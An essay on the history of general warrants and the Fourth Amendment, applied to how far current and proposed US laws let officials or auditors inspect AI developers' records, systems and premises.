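English law gave little support to a colonial judge who wanted to refuse a general writ of assistance. English courts had recently condemned general warrants in cases arising from the government's pursuit of John Wilkes, a member of Parliament and journalist. But in 1765 Lord Mansfield, the chief justice, had distinguished writs of assistance from those warrants because an Act of Parliament authorized them. A colonial judge could either go further than Mansfield and call the writs unconstitutional, or offer a special writ instead, since the 1767 Act did not specify which kind to issue.

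Smith thinks the second course misread the law. Under the Act of 1662 every writ came from one office in London, where clerks could take days or weeks to produce it. If an officer in a distant port had needed a new writ for each search, he would hardly ever have caught anyone, so Parliament must have meant the writ to be general. This argument is good for England in 1662 but weaker for a colony with its own issuing court, although the customs officers insisted that even a local court was too slow.

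Politics clearly played some part in the refusals. They came during a boycott of British goods over the duties that the writs would help to collect, and judges had to live among the people whose cellars the officers wanted to search. Judges could also safely offer a special writ if nobody would come forward to swear the oath. Where the paperwork was lost, that was not a constitutional objection to the writs. In Massachusetts, the judges did grant the writs, and Hutchinson later blamed this for his political downfall, according to Cuddihy's *Paxton's Case* (1986).

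But politics does not explain all of the opposition. Belcher was willing to help the customs service but still disliked leaving a writ in an officer's hands. Judges in colonies that refused outright raised the same objection. Cuddihy reports that between 1763 and 1766 Massachusetts courts rejected the customary search warrants against felons, probably under the influence of the 1761 argument. Those warrants had nothing to do with customs duties, and merchants gained nothing from their rejection.

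## What did the founders forbid, and what inspections did they allow?

When Americans wrote their own search rules, they also drew on the English cases against general warrants, the two best known being *Wilkes v Wood* and *Entick v Carrington*. Secretaries of state, the Crown's senior ministers, had used these warrants to hunt for critics of the government. Publishing such criticism could be the crime of seditious libel.

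### Wilkes v Wood (1763)

In April 1763 the 45th issue of the *North Briton*, a political weekly, attacked the king's speech to Parliament. Lord Halifax, a secretary of state, issued a warrant to arrest its authors, printers and publishers without naming any of them. On April 30 four of the king's messengers, who carried out such warrants, went with a constable to John Wilkes's house.

Witnesses in *Wilkes v Wood*, a case in the Court of Common Pleas, said that after Wilkes had gone, the messengers had a smith open four locked drawers. They put all the papers they could find into a sack, along with Wilkes's pocketbook, and made no inventory. One messenger brought word from Halifax that they should seize all manuscripts.

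Wilkes sued Robert Wood, a government secretary who was present during the search, for trespass. Halifax admitted in court that he had made out the warrant three days before he received any information. The government's lawyer argued that secretaries of state had issued such warrants since before the Revolution of 1688. He added that a recent Act for arresting vagrants allowed general searches, and that he had never heard anyone call it unconstitutional.

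Chief Justice Charles Pratt, who later became Lord Camden, rejected the argument from past practice. The warrant named no offender, so it left the messengers free "to search wherever their suspicions may chance to fall". Pratt told the jury that such a power would be "totally subversive of the liberty of the subject". He said they could award Wilkes more than he had lost, to deter officials from doing the same. The jury took about half an hour to award Wilkes £1,000.

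In 1765 the judges of the King's Bench, another high court, took the same view of these warrants in *Leach v Money*. Lord Mansfield said a magistrate, not the officer, should judge whether the information justified a search or arrest. Two of his colleagues added that "no degree of antiquity can give sanction to a usage bad in itself", according to The Founders' Constitution, a collection of historical documents. But the court did not have to decide the case on that ground, because the messengers' side conceded that the messengers had not followed their warrant.

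### Entick v Carrington (1765)

Wilkes's success encouraged earlier targets of these warrants to sue, according to vLex's *Wilkes Cases*. One of them was John Entick, whom an informer had accused of writing for the *Monitor*, another paper critical of the government. On November 11, 1762, four messengers had walked through the open front door of his house in Stepney, on the edge of London. They stayed four hours, read his papers and took many away. In *Entick v. Carrington*, the jury set his damages at £300 if the Court of Common Pleas found the search unlawful, which it did.

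This warrant named Entick and listed the offending issues of the paper. Endicott, in *Was Entick v Carrington a Landmark?*, argues that the case therefore went beyond the earlier ones. The warrant's main fault was that no law allowed a secretary of state to issue such a warrant, whether or not it named someone. It was still general in one respect, because it covered all of Entick's books and papers.

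Camden began with property rights. Anyone who entered another person's land without permission committed a trespass unless some law excused it, so the messengers had to show that such a law existed. "If it is law, it will be found in our books," he said, but they could find no such law there.

The lawyers for the messengers compared the messengers' warrant to one for stolen goods. Camden replied that the owner of stolen goods had to swear that someone had taken them and say where they were. The owner also had to go on the search to identify them, and was liable for trespass if they were not there. In Entick's case, nobody had to show that he possessed any criminal papers, and nobody was there to separate them from the rest. Camden refused to fix the search power by adding safeguards such as an inventory, saying that judges who did so would be making law instead of applying it.

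Camden was especially concerned about private papers, which he called a man's "dearest property". The messengers had exposed Entick's secrets before any court had found him guilty. Camden also compared a search for evidence to forcing a man to accuse himself, which the law did not allow because it would hurt the innocent as well as the guilty.

The government's last defence was state necessity. Its lawyers said ministers needed this power to suppress sedition, and that it was better to stop a libel before publication than to punish the author afterwards. Camden answered that Parliament, if it agreed, could revive the Licensing Act, which had lapsed in the 1690s. That Act had let officers search for unlicensed books but seize only suspected libels. He rejected the idea that crimes against the state deserved different rules, saying "the common law does not understand that kind of reasoning".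 He said the king could not declare that necessity excused breaking the law, so neither could the king's judges.

Camden's answer stopped ministers from creating a search power by pleading necessity, but Parliament could still grant one. The House of Commons made the same distinction in April 1766, when it voted that general warrants were illegal "except in cases provided for by act of parliament". That exception let customs officers keep their writs of assistance.

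One speaker at Wilkes's trial had gone further, saying that even an Act of Parliament could not justify a proceeding contrary to the spirit of the constitution. Endicott attributes the remark to Camden, but in the trial report it appears to come from James Eyre, the Recorder of London, who was arguing for Wilkes.

Camden also may not have spoken all the famous lines in *Entick*. They come from Francis Hargrave's report, published in 1781. Two manuscript reports written closer to the time of the case do not contain them, according to Lincoln's Inn, the London lawyers' society that holds one of the manuscripts. The Americans who wrote the first state constitutions therefore had to rely on a shorter report of the case, but Hargrave's version was in print by the time Congress debated the Fourth Amendment.

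### From Virginia to the Fourth Amendment

The English rulings restrained ministers but not Parliament, so Americans who objected to the writs needed a rule that would bind legislatures too.

Virginia's Declaration of Rights of June 1776 condemned general warrants that ordered an officer "to search suspected places without evidence of a fact committed", or to arrest people without naming them or describing their offence. It called such warrants "grievous and oppressive" and declared that they "ought not to be granted". Pennsylvania's declaration, later that year, added an opening statement that people had a right to be free from searches and seizures of themselves, their houses, papers and possessions.

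John Adams, who had taken notes on Otis's speech in 1761, drafted the search article of the Massachusetts constitution of 1780. The article gave everyone a right to be secure from "all unreasonable searches, and seizures". A warrant had to rest on an oath and specify the people or objects sought. Warrants were allowed only in the cases, and with the formalities, set by law.

The federal Constitution of 1787 did not ban general warrants. Patrick Henry warned Virginia's ratifying convention in 1788 that without such a ban "any man may be seized, any property may be taken". James Madison proposed an amendment the following year, and a committee of the House of Representatives revised it.

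Madison had wanted to protect people in "their persons, their houses, their papers, and their other property". The committee replaced "other property" with "effects", which dictionaries of the time defined as goods or movable belongings. Davies (1999), in *Recovering the Original Fourth Amendment*, thinks this change left houses as the only buildings the amendment protected. The new government would depend on customs revenue, so the committee may have wanted to leave Congress free to authorize searches of shops and warehouses.

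The committee left no record of its discussions, so this is only an informed guess. Akhil Amar, a constitutional scholar, reads "effects" as a catch-all that covered other buildings and even ships. If Davies is right, the amendment originally did not protect a company's offices, although modern courts do protect business premises.

The House later changed the wording again so that it directly ordered that "no Warrants shall issue" unless they met the amendment's conditions.

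### What did "unreasonable" mean?

Scholars disagree about what the founders meant by "unreasonable", and so about when an officer needed a warrant.

Amar argued in 1994 that the core of the Fourth Amendment was "neither a warrant nor probable cause" but reasonableness. The text does not require a warrant for every search, and the first Congress allowed some searches without one. Amar also thinks the founders distrusted warrants because an officer who had one could not be sued for trespass. An officer without one would have to defend his search before a jury, like the one that decided for Wilkes.

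Davies finds little evidence for this. None of the legal authorities from the period that Amar cites used reasonableness as the test for a warrantless search. The sources Amar cites to link warrants with the loss of jury trials complained about general warrants, not special ones. Otis and the colonial judges who refused general writs were willing to accept special ones. The founders also wanted to prevent bad searches, not just compensate people afterwards. Their declarations banned officials from even issuing a general warrant.

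Davies concludes that the founders meant only to ban general warrants. They had no need to regulate officers acting without warrants, because those officers had very little power. A constable, for example, could usually justify an arrest without a warrant only by proving that someone had actually committed a felony. An officer almost always needed a warrant to search a house. If he broke the law, people regarded this as his own trespass, not an act of the government. The danger was that a legislature might authorize general warrants, as Parliament had done.

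On this reading, Adams would have understood "unreasonable" to mean illegal in principle, and the word did not call for weighing the circumstances of each search. Davies traces it to Coke's phrase "against reason", which Otis had used against the writs. Davies still thinks modern courts should regulate searches without warrants, because officers have gained far more power since 1791 and a literal return to the old meaning would "subvert the larger purpose" of limiting their discretion.

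In *The Original Fourth Amendment*, Donohue (2016) agrees that "unreasonable" meant against the reason of the common law. But she thinks entering without a warrant was itself unreasonable in this sense, so the amendment's first clause prohibited it. Except when pursuing a known felon, the government needed a special warrant to enter "any home, warehouse, or place of business" against the owner's wishes.

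William Cuddihy's history of the Fourth Amendment supports a broader reading than Davies's. Donohue quotes his conclusion that the amendment expressed "a family of ideas". In a 2012 reply to Davies, Cuddihy argued that people before the Revolution condemned general searches of houses, whatever legal authority was claimed for them, so the founders could not have objected to general warrants alone. Donohue faults Cuddihy too, for treating the amendment's first clause as a broad principle rather than an independent restriction on entry.

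Mannheimer (2015) suggests instead that the amendment fixed only the rules for warrants and left most other limits on federal searches to state law. *Searching through History Searching for History* (1996), a review of Cuddihy's work, warns that lawyers' histories of the amendment have been incomplete. That seems fair, because most of these writers also have a view on how courts should decide cases now.

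Davies and Donohue both think the founders expected officers to get a special warrant to search a house. They disagree much more about businesses, where the best evidence is the laws Congress passed at the time.

### Ships and houses in the 1789 Collection Act

Congress passed the Collection Act on July 31, 1789, a few weeks before the House debated the Fourth Amendment. Section 24 let customs officers search a ship without a warrant if they had "reason to suspect" it carried goods hidden from customs.

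On land, however, an officer who suspected that someone had hidden goods "in any particular dwelling-house, store, building, or other place" had to apply to a justice of the peace "on oath or affirmation" for a warrant to enter it. He could search it "in the day time only", and only for those goods. This was very close to the special warrant Otis had asked for in 1761, and it covered shops and warehouses as well as homes.

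Amar points out that the Act allowed officers to get warrants for buildings without saying they had to. Donohue answers that the lack of a ban does not amount to permission. Davies adds that the same section expressly allowed ship searches without a warrant, and that the Act gave officers no other power to enter a building. An officer who went in without a warrant would therefore have been trespassing. The reading that officers needed a warrant is the stronger one, although no record survives of the House debate on this part of the Act.

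The Act required importers to swear oaths and produce invoices, and did not treat these demands as searches. When the House debated the right not to testify against oneself, John Lawrance, the Act's main author, moved to limit it to criminal cases, which Davies thinks he did to protect these customs procedures. The first Congress could require a business to hand over routine records while making an officer get a warrant to enter its warehouse.

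### Registered distilleries in the 1791 excise

An excise is a tax on goods made or sold within a country. Congress passed an Act on March 3, 1791, to collect one on spirits, borrowing from English excise law. Davies explains that distillers had to register the buildings or rooms where they made or stored spirits. Excise officers could inspect those places at any time during the day, without a warrant or any suspicion of wrongdoing.

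An officer needed a "special warrant" from a judge or justice to enter anywhere else. Someone had to swear to "reasonable cause of suspicion", and the judge or justice had to be satisfied with it. The officer also had to search "by day, in the presence of a constable or other officer of the peace". The Senate tried to remove the constable requirement, but the House insisted on keeping it.

Together the two Acts set these rules:

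| Place | What the officer needed | Limits on the search |
|---|---|---|
| Ship (1789) | Reason to suspect hidden goods | Customs fraud only |
| House, shop, warehouse or other building (1789) | A warrant for that place, based on sworn suspicion | Daytime; only for the suspected goods |
| Registered distillery or spirits store (1791) | No warrant or suspicion | Daytime; only the places the owner had registered |
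| Any other place suspected of hiding spirits (1791) | A special warrant, based on sworn suspicion | Daytime; with a constable or other peace officer |

English law had also required excise officers to justify some searches under oath. Donohue cites *Cooper v Boot* (1785), in which the King's Bench discussed an Act from the reign of George I that required an officer who suspected hidden goods to state his grounds on oath before a justice or an excise commissioner. In *Bostock v Saunders* (1773), a man won damages from an officer who had searched for smuggled tea, because nobody could show probable cause at the trial. One of the judges distinguished the protection of private homes from that of businesses.

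English excise officers had a reputation for going wherever they liked, and supporters of the American bill tried hard to distance it from that practice. Alexander Hamilton, the treasury secretary, assured the House that officers would have no general power to search dealers' houses and stores. They could inspect at their own discretion only in "those places, which the Dealers themselves shall designate".

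Representative William Smith acknowledged that one of the main objections to the excise in England was that it opened people's houses, their "castles", to inspection. But he asked how this bill violated "domestic tranquility" when it let officers enter only the places that owners had set aside for storing spirits.

### What the two Acts imply about businesses

The distillery inspections are hard to reconcile with Donohue's view that officers needed a special warrant to enter any place of business against the owner's wishes. She might reply that distillers agreed to let officers in when they registered their buildings. Davies considers that explanation but found nobody at the time who offered it.

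Amar's reading fits the rules for distilleries and ships, since Congress could have thought it reasonable to inspect both without warrants. It does not easily explain why Congress required a special warrant for every other building.

Davies's theory explains the distillery inspections more easily. If the amendment protected only houses, Congress could treat business premises as it liked, and it chose to require warrants for shops and warehouses as a matter of policy. But a registered room could be part of someone's house, so even this explanation fits imperfectly. Davies admits that the evidence is "less than definitive". The states did not ratify the Fourth Amendment until December 1791, nine months after Congress passed the excise, and apparently nobody challenged the inspections in court.

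The Acts do show that the generation that rejected open-ended searches of houses also accepted routine inspections of at least one named trade. Congress limited these inspections by place, time of day and purpose instead of requiring suspicion, and it required a warrant everywhere else.

The 1791 Act would be a fairly close precedent for a law that let inspectors visit an AI developer's registered data centres to check its computing equipment. A law that let them open any room or file would look more like the English power that Hamilton promised not to copy. The Act is also weak evidence for a right to read a company's internal messages, because it allowed inspection of the places where people made or kept spirits. Camden's concern about private papers would still apply to those messages.

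### The excise had bitter enemies

One objection is that many Americans never accepted excise inspection. During the House debate, Representative James Jackson predicted that people would not submit to officers whom the law allowed "to penetrate into the inmost recesses of houses". Representative Josiah Parker doubted whether the government could protect the officers while they searched.

Parker was right to worry. In July 1794 opponents of the tax in western Pennsylvania burned down the house of John Neville, the regional excise inspector. President Washington called out about 13,000 militia to put down the Whiskey Rebellion. Congress repealed the tax in 1802.

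Much of this anger was about paying the tax, which fell heavily on small farmers who turned their grain into whiskey, so it is hard to tell how much the inspections caused. The anger also does not prove that people thought the inspections unconstitutional. Jackson and Parker both complained about searches of houses, and the bill's supporters replied that officers could not enter a house at will. That reply helped them defend the bill in 1791, but they could make it only because the bill did not let officers search everywhere.

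## What access to AI developers do American laws and proposals give?

In 1791 Congress let excise officers enter registered distilleries without a warrant. No American law written for AI developers gives officials a similar right to enter their offices or data centres, or blanket access to their systems. Three states require reports, and Illinois also requires private audits. The federal government's scheme for early access to new models is officially voluntary. Two bills in Congress would let officials demand internal material, with some limits.

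### What developers must report to the states

California acted first, with Senate Bill 53 (2025), or SB 53. It covers companies that train a "frontier model", meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Companies must also report "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury.

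New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same pattern. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its terms come from an amending bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January. Illinois came next with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, making Illinois the first state to require outside audits of AI models, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

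| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enacted September 2025 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Signed July 2026; audits begin in 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; also the attorney general for incidents |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
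| Summary of risks from models used internally | Every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule | Every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule | Every three months, unless the agency agrees to another schedule |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

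In all three states the attorney general has to sue to collect these penalties, so a company gets a court hearing before it pays.

The company writes the reports, and it can remove information from the published versions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the full text for five years, but none of the three laws lets the regulator ask to see that text. An attorney general who sued the company could try to get it through the court. Other agencies have general investigative powers. The Federal Trade Commission used its powers to subpoena Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in October 2026.

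New York's law has the most open-ended clause, which lets the new office add reporting or publication requirements if it thinks they will help safety and transparency. The office could ask companies to write down much more, but it could not use this clause to search their files.

New York and Illinois also make large developers register and list their offices in the state. The state learns only who owns the company, where it is and whom to contact. Unlike registration under the 1791 excise, this gives inspectors no right to enter.

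*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to manage their own risks while giving government bodies the power to verify what they claim. SB 53 gives officials less power to verify than this suggests. It penalises false statements and protects employees who report dangers, but it does not let officials test a model or examine a company's records. The state therefore depends heavily on insiders coming forward, and they may be as reluctant as Hutchinson's informers. SB 53 tries to protect them by banning retaliation against employees who work on safety incidents and requiring large developers to offer an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

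### Who carries out the Illinois audits?

Under the Illinois law, developers will choose and pay the private auditors who inspect their AI systems. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* described the law as enabling "independent inspections of AI systems".

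The auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements, including its duty to follow its own framework. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs for this, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read them on the company's premises, and can forbid copying or note-taking.

Illinois itself gets much less access. The company sends the emergency management agency and the attorney general a redacted copy of the audit report. Both offices can also request access to the report, but the company may still redact it. The law doesn't give the state a right to demand an unredacted report, though the legislature evidently thought the state might obtain one, because another clause exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public records requests.

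### Voluntary access for the federal government

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary scheme for companies to submit frontier models for government review 30 days before release. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The order expressly disclaims any power to create licensing or permit requirements, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The order focuses on security and treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

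*The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) points out that by mid-October the administration had not published the framework for these reviews, so it was unclear even which models it covered. In early November, The Information reported that officials were refusing to release information about it. The public therefore cannot check what reviewers may see, how long they may keep it or what happens to a company that declines a review.

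The scheme also may not be fully voluntary. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the administration regularly blocks releases "based on unspecified criteria". After seeing this, a company may not feel free to refuse the government an early look at its next model. Whether its agreement would then count as consent is a separate constitutional question.

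The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with Trump on September 29, is another set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. A company that missed the December deadline would not be breaking the law, because the Accord is voluntary.

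### The two bills in Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a federal system of licensed private auditors, called independent verification organisations. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23 with five co-sponsors from both parties, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The strictest rules would apply to developers that, over three years, have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each of these developers would have to hire a verifier licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

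In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme.

| | FRONTIER Act: private verifier | FRONTIER Act: federal officials | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | An auditor the developer hires and the government licenses | The Under Secretary and the US Attorney General | The Secretary of Energy |
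| To what | Unredacted records, staff, systems and other information reasonably necessary for the assessment | The verifier's unredacted report and supporting materials | Anything necessary for the programme, which may include code, training data and model weights |
| When | On request, with a report at least every six months | On request | On request |
| Penalty for refusing | Up to $1 million a day | No fine stated, but a court can order the developer to comply | At least $1 million a day, and a ban on releasing the model |
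| Review before penalties begin | None stated | A judge decides whether to issue the order | None stated |

### How much could officials see under the FRONTIER Act?

The bill gives verifiers "timely access upon request", which leaves the developer some room to arrange when and how. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, instead describes access to unredacted material "at any time". Under the bill, the developer may also set reasonable security rules, if they are narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The verifier must disclose in its report any significant limits on what it could see.

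The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment "at any time" to check earlier findings, see whether the developer had fixed a problem, or monitor a significant change in risk. A private verifier would still carry out the assessment.

Federal officials could ask for what the verifier had found, but they would not search the company themselves. They would not need an incident, a suspicion or a judge's approval to ask. The bill does not define the "supporting materials" they could request, so if a verifier had copied a month of logs to check how a company monitored its AI agents, the Attorney General could apparently ask for those logs too.

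This is the part of the bill most like a writ of assistance. The Attorney General is the country's chief prosecutor, and the bill does not forbid using these materials in an unrelated investigation. It requires rules for handling sensitive information securely and exempts the materials from public records requests, but neither protection would stop prosecutors from using them. The main limit on officials is that this clause covers only the verifier's report and its supporting materials.

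The bill treats a refusal differently depending on who is asking. A developer that refused its verifier could be fined for each day it refused, and the bill states no way to have a neutral person examine the request first. The Attorney General would have to sue to collect the fine, but the potential amount would keep growing in the meantime.

The list of violations that carry a fine omits the clause on officials' access. If a developer refused the Under Secretary, the Attorney General could ask a court to order compliance, so a judge would hear the dispute before the developer had to pay anything. This safeguard is useful, but it may be a drafting mistake. In the sponsors' text of July 22, the list includes the subsection on state attorneys general, which imposes no duty on developers, so someone may have cited the wrong subsection letter. If Congress corrected the list by adding a fine for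 refusing officials, developers would lose the early hearing unless Congress also added a review procedure.

The bill has much more careful procedures for stopping a model than for demanding records. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. The developer could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and would get a decision within 30 days. A final order would last 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on a new finding, and the developer could challenge it in federal court.

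Smaller companies, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need only a yearly compliance audit like the one in Illinois. The bill seems to contradict itself on whether federal officials would see the full audit report. One clause gives them a redacted copy, but another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions, which would include the report.

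### Why the Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes closest to a writ

Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy would deal with the developer directly. The Secretary would decide what to ask for and would not need any sign that something had gone wrong. A developer that refused could not lawfully release its model.

The bill limits requests to what is necessary for the testing programme, but the programme covers loss of control, the use of AI as a weapon, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", so the Secretary could justify a request for almost anything about an advanced model. The bill has no rules on protecting trade secrets, on how long the department could keep model weights, or on what else it could use them for. A company might be able to challenge a request under general administrative law, but the bill would not pause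 the daily fine during the challenge.

However, the bill covers only developers of advanced AI systems and does not let officials enter buildings or search files themselves. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Unlike Paxton, the Secretary would have to ask the company for material, so the company would at least know what the government had asked to see.

### Proposals that are not yet bills before Congress

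On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), outside evaluators would not need a government licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. Anthropic's bill would give the government less power to act quickly, but it would require officials to convince a judge first, as Otis wanted customs officers to do before a search.

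The following month, Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). His "early outline" covers risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and the pace of frontier development. The embedded evaluators matter most for access. Anthropic now gives them access voluntarily, and a law could make it compulsory and permanent. How closely that access resembled a writ would depend on who chose the evaluators, what they could refuse to look at, and what they had to pass on to the government.

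Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes the most direct form of government inspection. Its blueprint would have federal examiners continuously test models and inspect safety practices, the way the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Private verifiers could do some of the work later, but the group thinks there is no healthy market for them yet. The examiners would check whether a developer followed its published safety framework and whether the framework met federal standards. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

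### Many frontier models may fall outside these rules

The three state laws and both bills define the models they cover as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than that.

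A company that has trained even one model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer, but its framework has to cover only its frontier models. The laws also define catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents in terms of those models. A verifier could therefore have wide access to a company and still have no duty to assess its most capable model, if that model is below the threshold.

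The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to set thresholds that capture the models posing catastrophic risk, taking into account improvements in efficiency. Those improvements are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers build a dangerous model with less computing power, but the bill would only allow the Under Secretary to raise it. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, subject to approval by Congress. California's technology department must recommend changes to its definitions every year from 2027, but it cannot make them itself.

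Lowering the figure would help, and the revenue and spending tests would still spare small companies the heaviest duties. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes eventually defining frontier models by what they can do. That definition would match the danger more closely but make the law harder to apply. A company can estimate how much computing power it will use before training a model, but someone has to test the model to find out what it can do. Regulators might then need access to a model just to decide whether the law covered it.

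## When may inspectors enter a business without a warrant?

If Congress gave officials a right to enter AI developers' offices or data centres, courts would judge the law by Supreme Court cases on inspections of apartments, warehouses, liquor sellers, gun dealers, mines, junkyards and hotels. Under these cases, an inspector generally needs a warrant unless the owner agrees to the visit. The main exception is for "closely regulated" industries, whose owners should expect inspectors to arrive without a warrant.

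### Camara and See: the warrant requirement

Until 1967, the Supreme Court required inspections to be reasonable but did not require a warrant, according to Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases*. Two cases that year changed the rule.

In *Camara v. Municipal Court*, a San Francisco housing inspector on a routine annual visit heard that Roland Camara was living in part of a ground floor where the building's permit did not allow it. Camara repeatedly refused to let inspectors in without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. The Supreme Court ruled for Camara. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained the reasoning in *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), which reviews the whole line of cases. Without a warrant, the person at the door cannot tell whether the law requires an inspection of his home, how far the inspector may search, or whether the inspector is authorized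 to be there.

The Court set a lower standard for inspectors than for police. A judge could approve an inspection without any reason to suspect that particular home, as long as the city followed reasonable standards, which could be based simply on the time since the last inspection, the type of building or the condition of the neighbourhood. This approval is called an administrative warrant. In an emergency, an inspector could still enter without one.

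*See v. City of Seattle* applied the same rule to businesses. The owner of a commercial warehouse had refused to admit a fire inspector who had no warrant, and the Court overturned his conviction.

An administrative warrant has only some of the safeguards James Otis wanted in 1761. It names the place to be inspected, and a judge approves it beforehand, but nobody has to swear that anything is wrong there.

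### Colonnade and Biswell: liquor and guns

The first exception came in *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970). A federal agent at a party noticed that the caterer, which was licensed to serve alcohol, might have violated tax law. Agents returned later, and when the company's president refused to unlock the liquor storeroom, one of them broke the lock and took some bottles.

The Court held that Congress could allow warrantless inspections of liquor businesses. It relied on English and colonial laws that had permitted them, and on Congress's own excise of 1791. The agents had still gone too far, because the statute punished refusal with a fine and did not authorize forced entry.

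In *United States v. Biswell* (1972) the Court extended the exception to gun dealing, a trade with much less of this history. A pawnshop operator with a federal licence to sell sporting guns opened a locked storeroom after a Treasury agent told him no warrant was necessary. The agent found two sawed-off rifles that the dealer had no licence to possess.

The Court thought these inspections were crucial to preventing violent crime and would work only if they were unannounced and perhaps frequent. Violations of a building code, by contrast, were hard to hide or fix quickly. A gun dealer also knew when he took the licence that officials would inspect his stock and records. The government sent him a copy of the rules every year, so unlike the occupant in Camara, he could tell what the inspector was allowed to do.

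### Barlow's and Dewey: ordinary workplaces and mines

The government next tried to extend the exception to almost every workplace in the country. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), an inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) asked to see the working areas of an electrical and plumbing business. He had no warrant and had not received a complaint, and the general manager turned him away.

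The Supreme Court agreed with the manager. It held that the federal wage and hour rules cited by the government did not make the business closely regulated, because they covered all businesses in interstate commerce. The government also argued that owners would hide violations while an inspector went to get a warrant. The Court answered that a judge could issue one *ex parte* (without telling the business), and that most owners would let inspectors in without a warrant. The statute gave inspectors "almost unbridled discretion" over when and whom to search. If inspectors needed a warrant, a judge could check that the law allowed the visit and that the agency had chosen the business under a neutral plan.

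In *Barlow's*, the Court also relied on the history of general warrants. Colonial merchants had especially resented them, because officials inspected their premises and goods to enforce Parliament's revenue laws. The Court concluded that the warrant clause must protect businesses as well as homes. Davies's later research casts some doubt on this conclusion, since he thinks houses were the only buildings the amendment originally protected. Three justices dissented because they thought inspections only had to be reasonable, and that issuing warrants without real suspicion diluted the warrant clause.

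In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) the Court allowed inspections of mines without a warrant. A federal inspector had returned to stone quarries to check whether a company had fixed earlier violations, and the company's president refused to let him in. Justia lists several differences from *Barlow's*. The mine safety law covered one industry, and it required at least four inspections a year of underground mines and two of surface mines. Congress had decided that surprise visits were necessary, and the Court deferred to it. If a company refused entry, the government had to go to court, where the company could object.

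The quarry company also argued that its trade had been under federal regulation only since 1966. The Court replied that the exception could not depend on a long history of regulation, because the government would then need a warrant to inspect a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power. This is the most useful passage in the cases for anyone who wants the exception to cover AI.

### The Burger test

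*New York v. Burger* (1987) began when police officers entered a junkyard that dismantled cars and asked for the owner's licence and his record of vehicles and parts. He had neither. They copied down identification numbers and found that some of the vehicles and parts had been stolen.

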